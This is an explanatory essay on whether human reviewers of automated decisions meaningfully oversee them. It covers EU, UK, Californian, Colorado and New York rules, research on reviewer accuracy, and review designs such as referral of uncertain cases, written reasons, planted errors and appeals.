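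The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of July 2026, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also supply it in a way that enables them, as appropriate, to understand its limitations, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, override the system and stop it. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, so it doesn't require a second person to confirm a refused loan or a rejected job application.

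The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A bank using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

The analyst with 200 files would test these rules. She can reject any recommendation, and she may be well trained, but she complains that a proper review takes 15 minutes and her manager allows less than two and a half. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but Article 26 doesn't mention time, and it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The bank would argue that the quota is a matter of staffing. A court would have to decide whether she had the necessary support without enough time for a proper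 review.

The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias looks weaker. Reviewers can know about a bias and still have it, and the provider can do little about a quota the bank sets. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals followed the AI that came with a warning about discrimination as often as they followed the fair one. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause automation bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

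None of these duties applies to lenders or employers yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply to the listed uses, including credit and hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

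The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, and now have to take measures to support their literacy. Article 26 still requires trained overseers for high-risk systems, so the change matters most for staff who use other AI systems. An employee who only passes on a low-risk system's recommendations may be the least likely to recognise a bad one.

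### Britain, California and Colorado

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the idea behind Article 22 but relaxes the prohibition. Organisations can make significant automated decisions more freely if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. This puts into statute roughly what the Information Commissioner had already said about rubber-stamping.

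California's privacy regulator is more specific about what the person has to do. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending and employment. To fall outside the rules, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If the analyst with 200 files skips the analysis, the employer is using automated decision-making technology. It must then give people notice, information about how it used the technology and, with exceptions, a way to opt out.

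One of these exceptions covers businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the result. California gave businesses already using the technology until 1 January 2027 to comply, so there was no record of enforcement by the end of 2026. The rules will also do little for many borrowers, because California's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that federal law already covers.

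Colorado's legislature took another approach in its 2024 AI law. It postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, so the original text is useful here mainly as an example of drafting. That text covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, even if a person made the final choice. Someone refused a loan or a job would get reasons, a chance to correct their data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible.

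| Rule | Can a human reviewer take a decision outside it? | What the reviewer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the decision is no longer "solely" automated | Not defined in the article; regulators require more than a token gesture |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes, if her involvement is meaningful | Not listed; the extent of profiling counts |
| California's privacy rules | Yes, if she meets all the conditions | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information, change the decision |
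| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | No, if the system is still a substantial factor | Review an adverse decision on appeal |
| EU AI Act | No, for listed high-risk uses | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system |

Rules that exempt decisions with real human involvement give companies a reason to pay for human reviewers, which may be good for applicants, but also a reason to exaggerate how much those reviewers do. Rules that apply whether or not a human is involved remove the reason to exaggerate, but a company then gains less by employing a reviewer who does more than the minimum.

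### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. Companies judge for themselves whether their software plays that large a role. An employer using a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The law doesn't require employers to appoint a human reviewer or forbid them to keep using a tool with bad results, though other discrimination laws might forbid that use.

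The city's rules define "substantially assist" narrowly. Software meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer could therefore weight a software score at 33 per cent, a recruiter's rating at 33 per cent and an interview at 34 per cent, and conclude that the law doesn't apply.

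Suppose two applicants receive the following marks out of ten.

| | Software (33%) | Recruiter (33%) | Interview (34%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7.66 |
| Applicant B | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6.68 |

The recruiter and the interviewer both preferred B, but A gets the job. The software had slightly less formal weight than the interview, but it decided the outcome because its marks varied more. If the recruiter and the interviewer give nearly everybody a 7 or an 8, the software will decide most other cases too. B's lawyer could argue that the score had overruled two people, which would bring the tool under the law. But the lawyer would first have to learn the scores, and an employer that considers itself exempt has no legal duty to mention the tool.

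For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search employers' websites for the required documents, as a job applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice, fewer than 5 per cent in each case. Employers without the documents had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider can't distinguish these employers from ones that ignored their obligations, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance".

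In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the agency. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

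Rejected applicants who have seen no notice have little reason to suspect that software ranked them, which may help explain why so few people complained. The two investigations counted documents rather than hiring decisions, so the law's effect on who gets hired remains unknown. They can't show whether employers who published an audit then chose better software or treated applicants more fairly.

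### Green's objection

New York's law fails partly because employers can avoid it and the city rarely checks compliance. Green argues that many oversight rules would fail even if everybody obeyed them. He surveyed 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance, on how people should oversee algorithms in government, and sorted them by what they emphasised.

| Approach | Policies | Green's objection |
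|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Misses most controversial tools, which already involve a person, and invites rubber stamps |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People tend to override the wrong recommendations |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No precise definition, and its components are hard to achieve or don't improve decisions |

Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement about an individual case, as when a bail judge decides whether to follow a recommendation. He cites research in which people deferred to faulty software, discounted accurate software, or checked less actively for problems. He also criticises the right to ask for human review afterwards, because applicants must know about the right and have the means to use it, and the refusal may already have harmed them by then.

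He also argues that a human reviewer can make things worse by legitimising a tool that an agency shouldn't use. Ten of the documents in his survey concern controversial risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare, and all ten stress that people keep their discretion. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* and the Indiana Supreme Court both allowed risk scores at sentencing partly because judges could decide how much weight to give them. This assurance makes the tool easier to accept, and if something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can point to the person who had discretion. The operators Elish describes were in a similar position after the Three Mile Island accident.

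The objection is strong, but Green's two claims need separate evidence. His claim that people oversee algorithms badly is empirical, and some later results are more encouraging than those he had in 2022. The judge in Dane County made fewer errors than the recommendations alone would have, and Jobindex's recruiters chose a more balanced group of candidates than the software's first choices. But in one city, about 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, which fits his view well.

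The claim that human discretion legitimates these tools depends on what would have happened without it. Courts and agencies clearly cite that discretion when they defend the tools, but this doesn't prove they would otherwise have given them up. Indiana's judges might have found another reason to admit risk scores. Being told that "the judge decides" has probably discouraged some people from asking whether the score was any good, which would be harmful even if nobody intended it.

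Green would prefer agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it. They would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This would move the moral argument to the stage where people choose the target and the cut-off. The proposal is for governments, though, and it's hard to see what public body would have to approve an ordinary bank's scorecard.

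### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare careless use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, where a company makes a product sound cleaner than it is. They object that the phrase reassures people without indicating what the human sees, when she can intervene or whether she ever changes anything.

The phrase "in the loop" comes partly from control engineering, where a sensor sends information to a controller, the controller instructs a machine, and the sensor registers the result. A person operating a remote vehicle is in such a loop because she sees what her instruction did and can correct it. An underwriter who refuses a borrower gets no such feedback. People also talk about keeping a colleague "in the loop" when they only mean copying him into emails. A company can use the phrase in this weaker sense while its customers think it is promising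 that a person has control.

Legal exemptions make the vagueness more useful to companies. The paper notes that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, and that the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions leave out many systems with some human involvement. The paper exaggerates in suggesting that the GDPR gives no protection to people affected by those systems, who can still see and correct their data. The SCHUFA ruling also makes it harder for a credit bureau to avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by claiming that a bank employee made the decision. But a company that makes both the score and the decision still has an incentive to claim human involvement.

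*Humanwashing* also cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination can still do better than the person alone, as when the person gets 70 decisions in 100 right, the software gets 85, and the two together get 80. The finding is evidence against a vendor's promise that adding a reviewer always increases accuracy. It matters less when the reviewer is there to show mercy or hear a reason that the software can't consider, because accuracy doesn't measure those benefits.

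The paper sensibly advises readers to ask what effect a human has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. It also says that a human with no evident effect is probably a case of humanwashing, but a bank that has never measured its reviewers' effect may be careless without being misleading. The paper doesn't count how many companies set out to deceive. It describes plans for surveys and observation of people who do this work, which would provide better evidence.

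### Can the duties be made effective?

Defenders of these laws can reply that critics have mostly described weak duties and weak enforcement. A rule against "solely" automated decisions is easy to evade if one click counts as human involvement, but a regulator could refuse to count it. Regulators could also examine the quota the analyst's manager sets, because a promise that she has authority means little if the quota is impossible to meet.

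Suppose an analyst records 200 reviews in an eight-hour day, and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Those reviews would take 50 hours, so an inspector could establish that she did not properly review most of the cases without knowing what she was thinking. Under California's conditions, the employer could not then truthfully claim that she had analysed every case. Under the EU AI Act, the inspector could argue that the deployer had failed to support her, although no court has yet decided whether "support" includes time.

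This is a good reply to the charge that meaningful involvement is only a slogan. It doesn't fully answer Green, because it makes a sham review easier to identify than a useless one. A bank could cut the quota to 32 files a day, train the analyst well and protect her from blame, and she might still overrule the software's good recommendations and accept its bad ones. She would meet most legal definitions of a reviewer, but applicants could be worse off than if the bank had followed the software.

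There is little evidence yet about how these duties affect decisions. Researchers could measure the effect of Kentucky's 2011 bail law because courts had recorded decisions before and after it, but that law recommended a particular outcome and didn't set standards for reviewers. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments established what two women could demand from credit bureaus, but they provide no evidence about whether better-informed applicants get more loans. Researchers can't begin a similar comparison for the AI Act's duties before December 2027, and they can do it only if banks and employers keep records of what their reviewers decided before the duties applied.

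## Which forms of human review work?

A human reviewer could improve an automated decision in several ways. She might know facts that the software lacks, such as why a defendant missed two hearings. She might show mercy and give someone a chance despite an accurate but unfavourable forecast. She might explain the result to the person it affects and listen to the reply. If she sees the same unfair result in many files, she might notice that the rule itself is wrong.

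Many people want human judgement for some of these reasons. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues surveyed 777 people in the United States for *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026). Each participant considered one of four scenarios and rated both human and automated decision-making on a five-point scale. The table shows the share who found each at least somewhat acceptable.

| Scenario | Human decision | Automated decision |
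|---|---|---|
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |

The preference for humans was statistically significant in every scenario except insurance. Participants wrote that a person could recognise that young adults and immigrants may not have had time to build a credit history, or that someone who was once in trouble had recovered. They also worried that employees would be prejudiced, moody or under pressure to meet quotas. Fewer than half accepted human decisions about prison, perhaps because the scenario put a company in charge of the sentence.

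The survey shows what people hope a human decision-maker will add. Participants rated people and software separately, so the survey doesn't show what they would think of an employee who checks software's recommendations, or whether such an employee would do what participants hope.

### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue that a person who oversees an automated system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, or enough knowledge to recognise a problem and choose a remedy. She needs enough self-control to pay attention and carry out her decision, which she may lack if she is exhausted or the job is unbearably dull. Finally, she needs fitting intentions. A racist who oversees university admissions may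 meet the first three conditions but still mark down students of colour.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes two government schemes that failed these conditions. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that received different levels of help. Advisers could officially override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported, and the government demanded repayment when the figures differed. Staff could stop a wrong demand, but their targets rewarded them for the number of notices they issued, and many processed the notices without a proper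 review.

Sterz and colleagues say that anyone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the result. This is consistent with the case of the analyst who has to sign 200 recommendations a day. She has no time to find the errors, so she is neither effective nor to blame for them. Similarly, Faas and colleagues found in the drone experiment that participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less influence on the crash.

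Employers can also influence reviewers' intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could make reviewers more likely to want to do it well. Sterz and colleagues warn against giving one person conflicting jobs. A recruiter responsible for both fairness and finding the best candidates may hesitate to invite someone the software ranks low, even if she suspects the ranking is unfair.

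The four conditions are more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study did worse than the algorithm, although they had legal authority and presumably wanted to decide well. Sterz and colleagues could say that those judges lacked sufficient knowledge, but a court would have discovered this only by comparing the judges' overrides with what defendants later did.

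### Counting corrections and new mistakes

Suppose a bail court uses software to make recommendations about 1,000 defendants, and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of these but also reverses 50 of the 900 right ones. The court now makes 60 + 50 = 110 errors, compared with 100 if it had followed the software every time.

This reviewer overrides 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations and fewer than 6 per cent of the right ones, so she is about seven times as likely to override a wrong one. She still adds more errors than she corrects, because right recommendations are nine times as common. To break even, she would have to be nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the software improved until only 20 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, she would have to be 49 times as likely. Improving the software therefore makes it harder for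 a reviewer to add to its accuracy.

So far we have counted all errors as equally bad. Suppose the software recommends jail for 60 people who would not have committed a crime, and release for 40 who will. A merciful reviewer frees 40 of the 60, but also frees 50 people who go on to commit a crime. A strict reviewer jails the 40 whom the software would have released, but also jails 50 more people who would not have committed a crime.

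| | Wrongly jailed | Wrongly released | Total errors | Harm if wrongful jailing counts double | Harm if wrongful release counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 60 | 40 | 100 | 160 | 140 |
| Merciful reviewer | 20 | 90 | 110 | 130 | 200 |
| Strict reviewer | 110 | 0 | 110 | 220 | 110 |

Both reviewers make 110 errors, but each does better than the software by one moral standard and worse by the other. The merciful reviewer prevents 40 wrongful jailings but adds 50 wrongful releases. She does more good than harm if wrongly jailing someone is more than 1.25 times (50/40) as bad as wrongly releasing someone.

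Even a court that agrees with the merciful reviewer may not need her. It could change the software's cut-off to recommend releasing another 90 people, starting with those at the lowest risk. If more than 40 of them behaved, the new cut-off would make fewer errors of both kinds than she did. Her mercy adds something a cut-off can't when her reason is unrelated to risk, such as a defendant's sick child.

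A laboratory experiment found a reviewer effect like the one in the example. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a post by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs, summarises their study of 292 students at ETH Zurich. The students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers told them, truthfully, that the two were equally accurate on average.

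When the students had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Letting them adjust the advice raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments reduced accuracy. They were less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and when they did, they tended to adjust it by less.

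Sele and Chugunova conclude that a human in the loop can increase the use of automated advice while making decisions less accurate. A bank could therefore win customers' trust by adding a reviewer who makes its decisions worse. But the students saw only a short profile, so they had little chance to add new facts, and predicting a maths score gave them no reason to show mercy. The experiment is strong evidence against asking people to improve a forecast by instinct, but much weaker evidence against letting a loan officer phone an applicant for more information.

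### Judging before seeing the score

Having a reviewer record her decision before she sees the software's score should reduce anchoring, because the score can't influence her first reading of the file.

Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case for a while before deciding partly countered this effect, although the participants liked the system less. Green also reports that asking people for a preliminary decision can improve how they use an algorithm, but he considers the idea promising rather than proven and says it needs more testing. Jobindex's recruiters looked at the software's candidates before searching for themselves, so their results can't establish whether a preliminary decision helps.

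A recorded first judgement also lets an employer see which decisions the score changes. If an underwriter changes her mind in 30 of 1,000 files after seeing the score, an auditor can examine those 30. According to EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. Without the officers' first judgements, an auditor can't tell from that figure how far they were deferring to the system.

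The main drawback is time, because the reviewer has to read every file properly. At 15 minutes each, the analyst could handle 32 files a day instead of 200. Judging first also doesn't correct her own prejudices, and she may defend a bad first impression because she has already written it down.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

A cheaper arrangement is to let software handle the easy cases and send the uncertain ones to a person. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse a version called selective abstention, in which the reviewer doesn't see the software's prediction if the software is too uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy. For a borrower with a probability p of repaying, this is

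H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is highest, at 1, when p is 0.5, and falls towards 0 as the outcome becomes more certain. For the applicant with a 0.97 chance of repaying, it is about 0.19. If a bank sent every applicant with an entropy of at least 0.9 to a loan officer, the officer would review those whose chance of repaying is between about 0.32 and 0.68.

Referral by entropy can discriminate even though the rule doesn't mention race or sex. Sargeant and colleagues point out that groups whom lenders excluded in the past often have shorter or less reliable credit records, which makes predictions about them less certain. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and the rule refers 100 from the first group and 300 from the second to a loan officer. People in the second group are three times as likely to wait longer for an answer and to have it depend on which officer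 reviews their application. Two applicants who are equally likely to repay could be treated differently because the software has data on fewer people like one of them.

In Britain, this could be unlawful indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. A claimant would have to identify the rule and show that it puts her group at a particular disadvantage. The lender could then defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reducing mistaken refusals. Sargeant and colleagues think this defence would be difficult, because the lender would have to show that referral reduces mistakes and that no alternative that discriminates less would work. Alternatives include correcting the model's errors about the group, using different thresholds for different groups, or showing the officer the prediction with a warning.

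Their analysis uses hypothetical models, and no court has tested it on a real lender. They also cite Angelova, Dobbie and Yang as evidence that most lenders' overrides do no good, although that study was about bail judges. Referral can also help applicants. The German couple who were waiting for a pension would have lost their loan if nobody had looked at the file. Referral gives a chance to people the bank would otherwise automatically refuse, but it exposes those the bank would otherwise approve to delay and the risk of a biased officer.

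Entropy is also a poor way to choose files for review at the bank with a cut-off of 0.80. An applicant at 0.50 has the highest possible entropy, but the bank has little doubt about refusing her. The applicant at 0.78, just below the cut-off, has an entropy of 0.76 and would not get a review. The bank would choose better with the earlier calculation, which compared the cost of a review with its expected benefit.

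### Warnings and delays

Sargeant and colleagues prefer what they call selective friction, in which the reviewer always sees the prediction and a yellow flag warns her if it is uncertain. Everyone goes through the same process, and the reviewer keeps information that might help her. The researchers think this approach is easier to defend in law, but say nobody yet knows whether it improves decisions.

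If the software predicts that an applicant will repay but adds a yellow flag to warn the loan officer, a nervous officer may take the flag as a reason to refuse. If the flags fall mostly on applicants from minorities, so will those refusals. Reviewers may also stop noticing flags that appear on every third file. Sargeant and colleagues compare the flags to the written warnings that *Loomis* requires on COMPAS reports, and they doubt that those warnings make judges more sceptical.

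Other designs slow the reviewer down with a compulsory pause or an extra step. This can be counterproductive if the workload stays the same. For the analyst with 200 files, a 30-second pause on every file would take up 100 of the 280 minutes she has for proper checks, cutting the number of checks from 20 to 12.

### Written reasons

Asking reviewers to explain their decisions may make them more careful. The explanations also give applicants reasons they can respond to, and can reveal a bad rule. If underwriters note 30 times in a month that the software handled parental leave incorrectly, the bank should correct the software.

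Many organisations ask reviewers for reasons only when they override the software. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may then accept a recommendation she thinks is wrong because she doubts she can justify the override in a report. She may also accept it to save time, especially late in the afternoon, if agreeing takes one minute and disagreeing takes ten. Green lists written justification and a supervisor's approval among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate.

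Sargeant and colleagues recommend that reviewers record why they agreed as well as why they disagreed. Overriding then no longer requires extra work, though reviews take longer and could produce hundreds of copies of the same sentence. A bank could reduce the work by asking for reasons in only a random sample of agreements, without telling reviewers beforehand which files it will choose. Even honest reasons may be unreliable, as the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggested.

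### Planted errors and audits

Airport security checks whether screeners are paying attention by using Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-rays they examine and tells them at once whether they missed one. EDPS recommends the technique for keeping people alert when real errors are rare. However, EDPS describes how the technique should work, which is weaker evidence than a measured improvement in screening.

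A bank could do the same with invented applications that contain another person's missed payment or an impossible salary. It should also include files with correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would get full marks. The bank would need a fair number of test files. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. If she catches 6 of 10, it could be from roughly 30 to 85 per cent.

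Planted errors can test whether a reviewer notices wrong facts, but not whether she shows mercy to the right people, because there is no agreement on who should receive it. They also take time she could spend on real applicants.

Green recommends checking overrides for racial disparities, which no single file can reveal. Suppose an underwriter reverses 12 of every 100 refusals for white applicants and 6 of every 100 for Black applicants. She may be favouring white applicants, or the software may have wrongly refused more of them. To find out, the bank could remove names and other signs of race from a sample of the files and give them to other underwriters. If they would reverse about 12 in 100 for both groups, that would suggest the first underwriter was favouring white applicants.

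Such an audit needs data on race and enough overrides to distinguish a pattern from chance. It also comes too late for the applicants in the sample unless the bank reopens their cases. The EDPS raises a similar concern about reviewing only samples of automated decisions, because people outside the sample may never learn of a mistake.

### Second opinions and appeals

The EDPS also recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which two people examine an important decision. The second can check the first person's work, or both can judge the case separately. Separate judgements take longer but make the second reviewer less likely to simply agree with the first.

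How the organisation combines the two opinions matters a great deal. In the example of 1,000 defendants, suppose two reviewers work independently and each overrides 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 50 in 900 of the right ones, as the original reviewer did.

| When the court overrides the software | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations reversed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
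| One reviewer objects | 40 | 50 | 110 |
| Either of two reviewers objects | 64 | 97 | 133 |
| Both reviewers object | 16 | 3 | 87 |

Requiring both reviewers to object makes their review useful instead of harmful if their mistakes are random, because two people rarely make the same random mistake. But if both distrust defendants with out-of-state addresses, as many of the bail judges did, they will reverse the same good recommendations. The rule also leaves 84 wrong recommendations in place, which may be unacceptable if most of them would put people in jail.

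An appeal lets the affected person supply facts that nobody inside the organisation has, such as that a missed payment on her record isn't hers. Reviewers on appeal can also concentrate on the few cases in which somebody has a specific objection. They are more independent if they report to a different manager from the first reviewer and read the objection before the score.

However, appeals mainly correct one kind of error, because the 60 people whom the software would wrongly jail have reason to appeal and the 40 whom it would wrongly release don't. An appeal system works a bit like the merciful reviewer, and its value depends on the same judgement about which error is worse. Green's objection to rights of review also applies, since many people won't know they can appeal, or will win too late.

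### When to remove individual discretion

It is sometimes better to take the decision away from the individual reviewer. The case for this is strongest when the software has done well in tests on similar people, the reviewer has no additional information, and nobody expects her to show mercy. The students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment were in that position. An applicant with a 97% chance of repaying also has little to gain from an underwriter's instinct, and might lose the loan because of it.

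Green sorts decisions by how much individual discretion they need and how far the algorithm deserves trust given the stakes. An algorithm deserves trust if public tests show that it is accurate and fair and that it predicts the right outcome, whether or not its users trust it.

| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or entirely automated | A person decides, using the algorithm only if tests show that it helps |
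| Untrustworthy algorithm | A person decides, using the algorithm only if tests show that it helps | A person decides alone |

People disagree about how much discretion a decision needs. A bank may regard a small loan as a routine calculation, while an applicant who fell behind on payments after a divorce may think somebody should hear why. A lender that automates such loans can meet part of her objection by letting her appeal to a person. It could also let staff override refusals but not approvals, if it thinks prejudice is more likely to cause wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals.

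Courts and employers could instead allow discretion only to reviewers who use it well, such as the minority of bail judges whose overrides improved on the algorithm. But Sargeant and colleagues note that nobody knows how to identify such people in advance, and it may take hundreds of decisions to tell a reviewer's skill from luck.

### Moving oversight to the institution

Green proposes that government agencies justify an algorithm in a written report and get public approval before using it. This would shift the main responsibility for oversight to the institution.

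In its report, the agency has to show that the use doesn't cross a "red line", such as a violation of human rights that greater accuracy wouldn't fix, and then that the algorithm suits the decision, using the two questions in the table. If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also has to test whether they can do so effectively. Green suggests starting with laboratory tests on members of the public, because they are cheap to recruit and the tests can reveal obvious problems. The agency would then test the professionals who will use the tool, and adopt it only if their decisions improve and they can perform the oversight that the agency has promised. After adoption, it would keep monitoring how they use the tool.

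Green's model for public approval in cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the existing procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts comments and responds to them.

The proposal reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring an agency to assume that human oversight doesn't work until it has evidence that it does. In the example of 1,000 defendants, tests on old cases could reveal the 110 errors before anybody went to jail because of them. The council could also debate whether wrongful jailing is twice as bad as wrongful release, which individual reviewers would otherwise decide according to their own temperament.

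Laboratory tests may not predict behaviour at work. Virginia's judges changed how they used their risk score within a few years, which no short experiment would have shown. Monitoring partly addresses this problem, and an agency could also run a trial like the one in Dane County.

A more serious worry is that Green's test applies to new tools, while the people they would replace may never have faced a similar test. If a council rejects a mediocre algorithm, defendants may be left with judges who make worse decisions. Green rightly replies that agencies can reject an algorithm and still pursue other reforms, but they often don't. The comparison would be fairer if the report also had to measure current decisions.

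Banks and employers have no council to satisfy, but they could run the same tests. A lender could give its underwriters 1,000 old applications for loans that it made, with the software's recommendations attached, and count how many of the software's mistakes they corrected and how many new ones they made. The test would leave out everyone the lender had refused, but it would still be better than assuming that the underwriters help.

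### The person affected

All these designs are meant to help a reviewer or an institution make better decisions about somebody else. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on human oversight for usually focusing on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person subject to the decision can still "understand, question, and reshape" it.

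This goes further than most appeals. Recourse researchers study what a person could change to get a better result, such as staying in a job for another year. Ji argues that such advice comes after somebody else has set the target. Suppose a lender refuses a woman because she spent two years caring for her father. Recourse advice would be to build a longer employment record. Contesting the decision in Ji's sense would also let her ask why the lender counts caregiving as a gap in employment, and give her some chance of changing that for the next applicant.

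Ji's argument is philosophical and mainly about how AI affects people's choice of careers and lives, so it doesn't describe a procedure for loans. Letting each applicant rewrite the rule for her own case would be unfair to the others, and the most persuasive people would probably gain the most. Giving applicants a say in the rule as a group is more practical. EDPS recommends that organisations include workers' representatives and affected communities when designing these systems, collect complaints once the systems are in use, and tell people what changed as a result. If the lender did this, the woman who cared for her father might still not get her loan, but she could find out whether the lender had stopped counting caregiving against applicants.
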